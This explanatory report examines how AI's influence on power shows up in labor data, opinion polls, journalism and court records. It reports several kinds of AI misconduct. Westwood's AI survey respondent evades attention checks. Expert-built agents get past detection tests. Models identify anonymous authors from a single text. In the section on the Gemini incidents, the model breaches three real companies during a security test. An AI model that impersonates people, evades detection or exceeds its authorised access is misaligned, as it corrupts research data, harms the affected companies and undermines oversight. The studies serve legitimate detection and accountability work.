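The figures can also show which workers are losing ground, by occupation, age or region, if the data include enough of them. The household survey records age and occupation but has few people in any narrow group. The tax records cover nearly everyone, but they were designed for collecting taxes, so they show where people work much better than what they do there.

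None of these sources shows who makes decisions. An engineer who rejects bad AI-written code and one who just clicks "approve" have the same job title, and probably the same pay, so they look identical in the statistics. If AI took over decisions while people kept their jobs and salaries, the jobs report would still look healthy. The figures don't show how much output AI produces, either. A firm that doubles its output with the same staff looks more productive, whether it bought AI tools or better forklifts. AI's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues want measured, would have to come from other sources. BLS has suggested that a redesigned household survey could help identify how AI affects the labor market, but its current priority is adding an online response option.

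### The dispute over young workers

The most closely watched evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from ADP, a private company that runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable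 gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people into these jobs, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

The employment data come from ordinary payroll records, but here too language models helped determine which jobs count as exposed to AI. The ranking of occupations relies on ratings partly produced by GPT-4, and the distinction between jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it assists comes from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. The result does not appear to depend on those ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including two that predate ChatGPT, and in each case young workers' employment in the most exposed group had fallen by 10 to 13%.

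Official data support the direction of the finding better than its size. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The margin of error for the Census figure includes zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services (21.3 and 23.1 points) but differ for education, health care and public administration. Changes to the Census survey's population weights may explain part of the difference. The household survey has too few young people in each occupation to resolve it.

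A third source, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), uses government records that link workers to their employers. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to higher interest rates. The records are independent of ADP and so provide a check on its sample, but they can't show whether the missing jobs were in exposed occupations.

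Other researchers don't see the effect, or don't attribute it to AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, which is unexpected if AI mainly threatens graduates' jobs. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work.

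Some of this conflict is only apparent. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation but isn't counted as unemployed, and neither is someone who stops looking for work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore be right about a 19% gap in exposed jobs while Fairlie and Wu are right that graduates' unemployment hasn't moved much relative to other people's. If both are right, the unemployment rate is a poor early indicator of displacement.

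Deming's objection about timing has a partial answer. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but the boom had unwound by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that. Controlling for remote work barely changes the ADP result, but controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline, from 18% to 9%. AI may be mainly affecting work that uses what colleges teach, in which case the control removes some of AI's effect, or something else may have hurt educated young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know which, and describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. There is fairly strong evidence that large firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

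### What counts as using AI

A better measure of which firms use AI would help settle the question, and the Census Bureau has one in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services," so a firm that used AI only to write advertisements or do its accounts could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any business function."

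The share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording of the survey question, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Under the new wording, it was 17.3% in November. The change in wording almost certainly explains most of this rise of more than seven points in two months, since the share had risen only about five points in the previous twenty. Plotting the two series as one line would show a surge in AI use that didn't happen. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, while the wording was constant.

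BLS is trying to avoid this kind of break in the household survey. People may answer differently on a website than to an interviewer, and a small difference in how they describe looking for work could change the measured unemployment rate. BLS therefore proposes to run the online version alongside the existing survey for about 18 months, with a separate sample of 45,000 households, and compare the results before combining them. It did something similar before the last major redesign, in 1994.

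The new Census wording is probably better, since much office use of AI isn't production in the old sense. The adoption rate also depends on whether it is measured as a share of firms or of employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32% of workers.

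## Public opinion surveys

Labor statistics can show that an engineer still has a job, but not whether her objections ever change a decision. Surveys come closer to measuring this because they include questions she can answer about her own influence. They are the main way to learn how much influence people across a whole country think they have. But AI can easily enter the process at the collection stage, since a survey website records only clicks and typed words.

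### What surveys can observe about power

Political scientists have long asked survey respondents whether they agree that people like them have no say in what the government does. Pollsters can ask a similar question about employers, such as whether management would drop a plan if most of the staff opposed it. They can ask whom people trust, and whom they would believe if a newspaper and a chatbot disagreed. They can also ask which decisions people let AI make for them last week, and whether they checked any.

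These surveys measure how much influence people feel they have, so they miss any loss that people haven't noticed. That feeling can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a lost election. Surveys are therefore better at showing how people experience a shift in power than at proving that one has happened. Their wording also needs to stay the same from year to year, because a new question can produce a jump like the one in the Census Bureau's figures for AI use.

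Who answers matters just as much. Researchers in Poland recruited respondents through Instagram accounts for the 2026 paper *Generative AI use before medical visits*. They acknowledge that they couldn't determine how many people saw the invitation or how respondents differed from those who didn't answer. Their survey can describe how its respondents use chatbots, but not what share of Poles do so.

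### Random samples and volunteers

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organization, picks home addresses at random from a national list and invites people by letter. Like the US household survey, this is a probability sample, so people cannot volunteer for it. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often after seeing an advertisement that offered rewards for taking surveys. The polling firm then adjusts the sample to resemble the population in age, sex, education and other traits.

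The margin of error belongs to the first method. If a share p of a random sample of n people gives some answer, then at the usual 95% level

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When a population is evenly split on a question, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. This margin can be calculated because random selection lets probability theory predict how much samples vary. The calculation doesn't apply to opt-in panels, because nobody knows the chance that a given person will join, and that chance may depend on the opinions the poll is measuring. Recruiting more volunteers only gives a more precise picture of the people who volunteer. Some firms publish a margin anyway, assuming that their adjustments have made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample, but the poll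 itself can't confirm that assumption. Even for a random sample, the margin covers only random sampling variation and leaves out non-response bias.

Opt-in polls are often good enough. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on methods, acknowledges that they can match probability polls on questions put to all adults, such as approval of the president. Their errors are larger for young adults and for rare behavior, partly because bogus respondents click through surveys for the reward and tend to answer yes. If 2% of people do something, and 6% of a sample is bogus and says yes half the time, the poll will report 0.94 × 2% + 0.06 × 50% = 4.9%, more than double the true figure. The same bogus respondents would not change the result on a question that splits the public evenly. Letting AI make important decisions may still be rare, and may be most common among the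 young, so opt-in polls probably measure it badly.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways of dealing with bogus respondents in a sample of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Of the sample, 18% claimed at least one of four things that were almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Removing them improved most measures of quality. Keeping only people who matched a voter register made quality worse, because the people who refused to give their names were more honest. All the remedies increased the poll's overstatement of the Democratic vote in 2024, because bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had partly offset that error.

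### The British church revival

In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on opt-in surveys by the polling firm YouGov. The surveys appeared to show that the share of 18- to 34-year-olds in England and Wales who regularly went to church had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. The report claimed a margin of error of 1% at a 99% confidence level. The standard formula gives about that margin for 13,000 people, roughly the size of the 2024 survey, but it applies to random samples, not opt-in ones. *Is there really a religious revival in England?*, an article in The Other Cheek, called the claim misleading for this reason.

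Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) compared the report with surveys that choose addresses at random. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of young adults who were churchgoing Christians was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. A survey of about 3,000 adults includes too few young people to establish a two-point fall, but it should easily have detected a tripling. The Labour Force Survey, which asks about religious identity rather than attendance, showed the share of young adults calling themselves Christian falling from 37% to 28%. Britain suspended that survey's unemployment figures because so few people responded, but it was still useful here because its faults had little to do with YouGov's.

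In December 2025 the political scientist John Curtice concluded that the British Social Attitudes data did not replicate the revival described in the Bible Society's "Quiet Revival" report. His paper received no media coverage in the following three weeks, while news outlets continued to cite the original report. The Bible Society retracted the report in March 2026, after YouGov found that parts of its quality controls had not been working during the 2024 survey. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* quotes the society as blaming human error at YouGov. The society still maintains that Christianity is growing, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026), and Church Times reports that it plans new surveys, some with probability samples.

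### Polls answered by AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI system could pass as a person in an online survey. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave his AI respondent 20 attention checks, the questions that pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in those 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. (The figure of 43,800 that also circulates counts every evaluation in the study, across 139 questions of all kinds.)

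Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led. Between 55 and 97 would have pushed the false lead beyond the margin of error. The numbers are small mainly because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,599 people is 16 respondents. Westwood doesn't claim that anyone submitted false responses to these polls in this way. He notes that an attacker would need accounts that the panel then selected, and that address-based samples are probably immune.

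The main reply comes from Prolific, a company that supplies online participants to researchers. Prolific's Andrew Gordon led a study in which five AI agents each completed a survey 25 times. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and misjudged none of 124 completed by people. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of the agents, so Prolific and Westwood agree that those checks are no longer adequate.

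Prolific paid for the study and sells the tool. Two of the authors are employees and a third used to advise the company. The others are academics who said Prolific didn't pay them. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, objects that outsiders can't test the tool. To prevent misuse, he has withheld the scripts that submit his own AI respondent's answers. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, has invited him to run the respondent against Prolific's checks, which would be a better test than either man has published.

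The study's human participants had the highest approval ratings on the platform, so it shows little about how often the tool would wrongly flag an ordinary, distracted person. Prolific chose all five agents and built one of them, and the study didn't test the tool against an outsider who had studied it. The tool flagged none of the 124 people, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. At that rate, a tool that caught all 10 AI agents among 1,000 participants would also flag about 24 real people.

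Estimates of how often AI agents answer surveys vary. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Prolific's team ran its tool on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found agents at or below 1% everywhere except Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where the rate was 11–16%. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), an academic team without Prolific's tool, got higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first surveyed 211 people in person to find tests that humans almost never fail, then counted the respondents on seven platforms who failed any of the five best tests.

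| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

Each platform's sample had only 76 to 205 people, so the figures are rough, and some of the respondents who failed may have been real people behaving oddly. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate, which is better evidence for the company's view of its panel than its own study provides. The differences between platforms seem to matter more than any overall estimate.

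Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could evade the tests. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. They never caught the agent whose designer knew all of them, but it was slow and cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that undetected agents are unlikely to be common. Their argument is good for people who cheat for the reward but weaker for someone who wants to move a poll, because 52 responses at that price would cost about $324, though the agents would still have to get into the sample.

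Their last result is the most relevant to observing AI's influence. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The MTurk average was 2.33, but fell to 1.22 without the suspect responses, closer to the 0.86 average among people interviewed in person. A poll about attitudes to AI could therefore overstate public acceptance of AI because AI had filled in some of the answers.

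Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that PNAS rejected, that passing one survey is easier for an AI agent than surviving in a panel, where it would need a credible account history and would have to get past checks on its behavior over many surveys. (Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.) Surveys that anyone can open from a link have no such history to check. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, and then the total jumped to 2,334, most of which they suspected AI had generated.

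People who misrepresent themselves may still be a larger problem for online surveys than bots. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts that researchers had taken for bots. When his team showed them pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of the problem respondents used the Indian names, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind such accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the work. Litman has a commercial interest in the question, but his evidence is hard to explain any other way. A panel with no AI respondents could still include many people who lie about where they live.

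### Real people, AI-written answers

Identity checks don't catch participants who ask a chatbot to write their answers, because they are real people with real accounts. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss this too. Such contamination is milder, but probably much more common.

The best figure for how many survey respondents use AI is still a self-report. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% of respondents said they used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a more recent pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been using a translator or moving their own draft, so 45% is not a rate of AI use. Mercer's reviewers classed only about 1% of the written answers in their opt-in poll as probably AI, but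 those answers were in an obvious style, and Mercer allows that subtler ones got through. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a study of about 3,000 Prolific participants, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which is due to run until the end of the year and should give a firmer number.

Researchers have trouble detecting AI-generated answers in their own data. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 reported AI-generated ones, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Most of the 44 judged by writing style, which a careful AI user can disguise.

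People have less reason to ask a chatbot for help with multiple-choice questions, so chatbot use mainly damages open questions, where respondents can raise issues the pollster never thought of. If a third of the answers come from a few chatbots, those answers will tend to share the chatbots' errors, and human readers can't recover what the respondents themselves would have written.

### Simulated respondents

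Instead of surveying people, some companies now ask a language model how people of a given age, income and party would answer, a practice called silicon sampling. According to *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025), the practice is attractive because surveys are expensive and slow, they tire respondents, and fewer people answer them. Kennedy reports that in many studies the simulated answers stereotyped groups, represented Republicans less well than Democrats, and understated how much people disagree.

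Westwood's data allow a rough measurement, although he built his AI respondent to be plausible rather than to match the population. He repeated an experiment that asks about a US military strike on another country and varies whether that country is a democracy. Among people in an earlier study, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy, a gap of 9 points. Among the AI respondents, the figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. More than a fifth of the people neither favored nor opposed a strike on a non-democracy, compared with fewer than 1% of the AI respondents. The model also identified the researchers' hypothesis in over 84% of trials. A newer model tuned on real survey data might well match people's answers more closely, and Kennedy acknowledges that the imitation may improve.

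Better imitation wouldn't remove Wihbey's objection that a model can't learn preferences nobody has yet voiced. Simulated surveys are also easier to manipulate. When Westwood added one instruction to the AI respondent's directions, the share naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. A dishonest pollster can falsify a human survey too, but has to involve or deceive interviewers and clerks, any of whom might talk, whereas a pollster using simulated respondents could do it without anyone else knowing.

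### Letters, doorsteps and interviewers

In address-based recruitment, the pollster chooses the households, so people can't volunteer and a cheat can't open ten accounts. According to Kennedy, members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so someone using AI could make roughly $22 a month, compared with a hypothetical $30,000 from flooding opt-in surveys. Pew Research Center's earlier *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) classed 4–6% of respondents in three opt-in panels as bogus, but only 1% in two panels recruited by address.

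Random selection controls who is invited to join a survey panel, but it can't guarantee who writes the answers. Most such panels work online, and Kennedy acknowledges that members can still consult a chatbot. Because each member counts only once, the harm is proportional to the number of people who do so. Randomly selected polls can also be badly run, and some were far off in recent elections because of faulty weighting. Address-based polls also cost more and are still open to non-response bias.

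Face-to-face interviews offer more protection against AI-generated answers, because the interviewer sees the respondent answer. None of the 211 people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in person failed their most effective test for AI. But an in-person sample can still be unrepresentative. Westwood suggests returning to student samples as well as address-based ones, but students do not represent the wider public. Gordon objects that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones and calls a wholesale return to them "extremely regressive." His objection holds for campus laboratories but has less force against surveys that send interviewers to randomly chosen homes, provided that enough people agree to take part.

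In-person interviewers can affect the answers people give. Someone who fears an employer or an official may be less candid with an interviewer than on an anonymous form, which is a serious drawback when the subject is power. Interviewers sometimes invent interviews, so survey managers have to call some households back. Fieldwork can also stop. The Labour Force Survey and the British Social Attitudes survey both moved away from in-person interviews, at least for a time, during the pandemic, so some of the change they recorded after 2018 could come from the switch.

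## Human journalism

Reporters can start from an event that nobody had decided to count, whereas labor surveys and polls cover only what their designers thought to ask about. For example, if a clerk mentions that her benefits office has stopped reading appeals and lets software decide them, a reporter can try to find out whether that's true. If it is, a statistical office may eventually add a question about it.

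Reporting is a poor way to estimate how common something is. A reporter who finds three cases of it can't tell how many others there are, because she found those three through people who had a reason to talk. The number of stories about a problem also depends on how many reporters are looking for it.

### From a tip to a correction

An investigation often begins when a source decides to pass on a fact. The source may lose their job over it, so they have to trust the reporter to keep their identity secret. Meeting in person helps, partly because a conversation in a park leaves fewer traces than an email.

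AI has made it riskier for anonymous sources to write to journalists. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. The risk depends heavily on how much a person has published. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. A prominent scientist who sends a newspaper an unsigned account is probably easier to identify than a clerk who has never published anything. Rewriting the text with AI only partly reduces the risk, so a careful reporter might paraphrase such a source instead of quoting them.

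The reporter then looks for documents that support the story, such as emails, contracts or court filings. People forge documents, so she often needs someone who handled the original to vouch for it. She also looks for a second source who learned the fact separately. Two employees who heard the same rumor from the same manager are little better than one, so she has to ask each of them how they know.

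Before publishing, a reporter puts her findings to the people they concern and gives them time to deny, explain or confirm. She can do this remotely, but it works better if she has some standing. A company can ignore a stranger's email, but if a newspaper is going to print the story anyway, a company that stays silent loses its chance to reply. Editors, and sometimes lawyers, decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish under the newspaper's name. Corrections depend on readers who know the facts, so a mistake about a benefits office may never come to light if nobody there reads the newspaper.

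Software can search documents and send requests for comment, but it seems less able to replace the steps in which one person decides to trust another. Some sources might prefer an anonymous form, just as some survey respondents are more candid without an interviewer in the room. But the newspaper would still have to establish who they were before relying on them.

### How the Gemini incidents became public

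In May 2026, Google's AI model Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a security test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Irregular told Google in late July, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents from Irregular's tests of their models. Google had not disclosed its incident when the Wall Street Journal asked about it in mid-September. The Journal published the story on Friday, September 18, and Google confirmed it the same day.

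A register of AI incidents compiled from companies' own announcements would, on September 17, have listed security testing breaches for three of Google's rivals and none for Google. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed such a breach. The register couldn't have shown whether Gemini had behaved better or Google had kept quiet.

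Google confirmed that a Gemini model breached three companies during a security test in May, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped its activity in all three cases and that the testing firm had changed its procedures. Google told the affected companies and federal authorities, but thought public disclosure unnecessary because the incidents did no harm. It compared them to a bug bounty, a program in which a company invites outsiders to find its security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, disagreed, saying the models were going beyond what they should be doing and carrying out real attacks. Google has not publicly named the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders have to take its word that the model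 stopped when it should have.

The story added only modestly to the evidence about the safety of AI models, because Google was the fourth company with the same trouble. Irregular regarded the case as a repeat of a known problem and said it had fixed the problem weeks earlier. The story was more informative about Google, which had known for about seven weeks and had decided that the public didn't need to know. A company's disclosures don't show what it has decided to leave out, so somebody outside Google had to ask.

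Several outlets had the story within a day, but they were not independent sources. Axios, where Sabin works, and Reuters had statements from Google and Irregular, which is good evidence that both companies accepted the main facts. For some details of the incidents, Axios and Reuters relied on the Journal, as did Rediff and A News. An AI tool that summarized all the articles would find wide agreement that came from only three sources, the Journal, Google and Irregular.

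The Journal's success doesn't show how many similar incidents no reporter has found. This incident took four months to become public, even though reporters were already covering failures in the same firm's tests.

### How much newspaper text AI writes

Newspapers use AI too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as at least partly AI-generated, though the share varied widely. The 9% that Finke and Casper cite probably comes from this study.

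| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All newspapers in the sample | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| English-language articles | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three newspapers | 4.6% |

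Weather reports were flagged for AI use most often, while articles about war (4.3%) and crime and justice (5.2%) were well below the average. Rates also varied by owner, with over 15% at two newspaper chains and under 1% at two others. In the opinion pages, guests such as politicians, executives and scientists used AI most, while veteran columnists were almost never flagged. People who read the opinion pages to learn what powerful people think may be reading a chatbot's version of it, though many politicians used ghostwriters before.

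These figures come from Pangram, an AI detector, and some of Russell's co-authors work for the company that sells it. They ran one test that doesn't require trusting the detector. Before ChatGPT came out, hardly anyone could have written a newspaper column with AI, so any column Pangram flags from that period is almost certainly a mistake. It flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.1%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the 186,507 articles, compared with the roughly 17,000 it did flag. Columns in national newspapers may be easier to recognize as human than a small newspaper's weather report, which often follows a template, so the true number of mistakes could be higher, but it would have to be far higher to explain the result.

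Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with 78.4% of Pangram's AI labels and 98.4% of its human ones. If that held across the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged

0.784 × 9.1% + 0.016 × 90.9% ≈ 8.6%

of the articles. The two programs therefore give nearly the same total while disagreeing about some of the individual articles. That is good enough for estimating a share and not good enough for accusing a reporter.

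The figure is more than a year old, and AI-written text has spread since. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster each year. This estimate covers web pages in general, but the share in newspapers has probably risen too.

Readers could take AI use into account if newspapers disclosed it. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. The researchers also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human. They found at least one made-up claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. AI may not be the whole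 cause of this gap, because the newspapers that use it most are often small and may have nobody to catch mistakes, whether made by a person or by AI. Newer models may also make up fewer claims.

### Which uses leave the finding to people

None of this shows who found the facts. A reporter who has software transcribe her interview with a nurse still chose the nurse, asked the questions and heard the answers. She can also replay the recording if a sentence in the transcript looks wrong.

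Journalists seem to use AI more often to edit articles than to write them, and editing also leaves the reporter to find the news. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Radcliffe in which over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a study of Turkish news media, cites a survey in which a quarter of the journalists surveyed used AI for news writing and social media posts. But only about 4% of the 34,608 bylined writers in the American sample had an article flagged for AI use. The surveys covered different people from those in the sample, and a journalist who has tried AI once or twice may answer yes. Many journalists probably also use it in ways that a detector can't pick up.

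Summarizing documents is one of those ways, and it matters more than editing. If an AI summary of a 300-page contract omits the one clause that gives a company control over a hospital's data, the reporter has no reason to look for it. If she then writes every word of her article herself, Pangram would correctly label it human, even though the AI's omission affected what she reported.

*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes an AI search tool that the *New York Times* built for the files the US government released about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Between February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of the reports it wrote in reply contributed to published articles. The newsroom warned reporters not to trust the tool's statistical claims. They had to check every finding against the documents it cited and add their own reporting.

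Those rules should catch nearly all false claims, because the reporter opens the document and sees that it doesn't support the tool's answer. They leave the rate of misses in the earlier formulas almost unchanged, because reporters don't open documents that the tool never returned. Someone would have to read some of those documents to learn what the search was missing. Reporters working without the tool would also have missed a great deal, since no newsroom could have read everything in the first weeks. But they might have missed different documents, because they would have followed their own contacts and hunches. When a hundred reporters use one search tool, they can all miss the same document.

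AI text can also enter journalism through the people reporters quote. Russell and colleagues found a Californian newspaper article that their detector labeled human-written but that quoted an official's apparently AI-generated statement about a school grant. The reporter had probably received the statement in writing and may not have known that AI wrote it. If the reporter had asked by phone or in person, the official would have had to answer in her own words.

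AI can influence even what the public considers at all. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) followed four Norwegian news organizations through the 2025 parliamentary election. All of them published quizzes to help voters choose a party, and most of the journalists who made the quizzes used generative AI extensively, but none of the quizzes carried an AI label. One journalist maintained that AI had no real influence on the result or on how they weighted the parties. That may be right, but voters had no way to judge it. The journalist may not have been able to either, because a model that suggests which issues belong in a quiz influences the result before anyone weights the parties.

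In January 2025 all four organizations required clear labels on content made with AI. By the campaign, two of them, VG and Dagbladet, had instead put a link to general information about AI at the bottom of every article, which doesn't tell readers which articles involved AI. One journalist compared using AI to using Google or phoning people, which newspapers don't label. The comparison is fair when AI only points to a fact that the journalist then confirms, but not when AI decides which facts to present.

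Russell and colleagues describe one outlet in the American sample as an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters, and they could find no trace of any staff. It resembles the outlet that Wihbey imagined, except that Wihbey's had a small human staff.

### Places without reporters

Without AI-assisted news, many American towns would have no news. *As newspapers close across the U.S., study finds Illinois is hard hit* (Northern Public Radio, 2024) reports that the number of newspaper journalists fell by 60% in the United States between 2005 and 2024, and by 86% in Illinois. Fortune (2025) reports that 136 newspapers closed in the past year and that the number of newspapers has fallen by almost 40% since 2005. The figures come from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, which tracks local news outlets every year.

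Medill counts 213 counties as "news deserts," with little or no local news, up from 150 in 2005. According to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025), another 1,524 have only one local news source, so its reporting can't be compared with another local outlet's. *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), Medill's own report, finds that local digital-only sites are multiplying and many are thriving, but they have not made up for the losses. Tim Franklin, a professor at Medill, told Poynter, a journalism institute, that many of the small owners now giving up lived in the communities their newspapers covered and had people's trust. Sources need that kind of trust to talk to reporters, and a new website can't earn it quickly.

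When a town's last reporter leaves, the council still meets and publishes its minutes, but people stop learning what the minutes leave out, such as who was angry, which contractor sat next to the mayor, or that the vote followed a private dinner. Researchers cannot count the stories that nobody wrote, but some have measured what happens to governments and companies after a newspaper closes.

In *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied how newspaper closures affect what American local governments pay to borrow money. After a newspaper closed, borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, which added about $650,000 to the cost of each bond issue. Government wages and deficits also rose. Gao and colleagues report that local economic conditions don't explain the effect, which matters because newspapers may close in places already in decline, where lenders would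 be wary anyway. They conclude that governments are less careful when nobody is watching. Lenders might also charge more because they know less about a place with no newspaper, even if its government behaves exactly as before. The rise in wages and deficits favors the first explanation, though both could be true.

Companies also seem to respond when a newspaper closes. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a closure, local facilities of publicly listed companies committed 1.1% more violations of the law and paid 15% more in penalties. The authorities caught these violations, so official records still captured some of what the newspaper would have covered, but they can't show how much misconduct both missed. Both studies concern ordinary waste and lawbreaking from before the current wave of AI. It seems reasonable to infer from them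 that a town without reporters would be slower to notice that software had taken over its benefits office, since the clerk would have no reporter nearby to tell.

Where local councils get no coverage, an AI tool that transcribes their meetings might let one reporter follow five councils instead of one, and attend in person when something in a transcript looked odd. That would clearly be better than no coverage. The gain would be smaller if the newspaper's owner used the tool to replace her, because the transcripts would continue but nobody would be there to meet the council clerk.

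## Court records

A company can ignore a reporter's questions, but if someone sues it, a judge can order it to hand over emails, contracts and spreadsheets relevant to the dispute. American courts call this process discovery, and it usually comes before any trial. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in recorded sessions called depositions, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury.

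Each side in a lawsuit pays lawyers to find mistakes in the other's account. The two sides argue from many of the same documents, so their errors aren't fully independent, but they want opposite outcomes and are unlikely to leave out the same things. The court clerk keeps what they file, and anyone can usually read it years later, though federal courts charge for online access.

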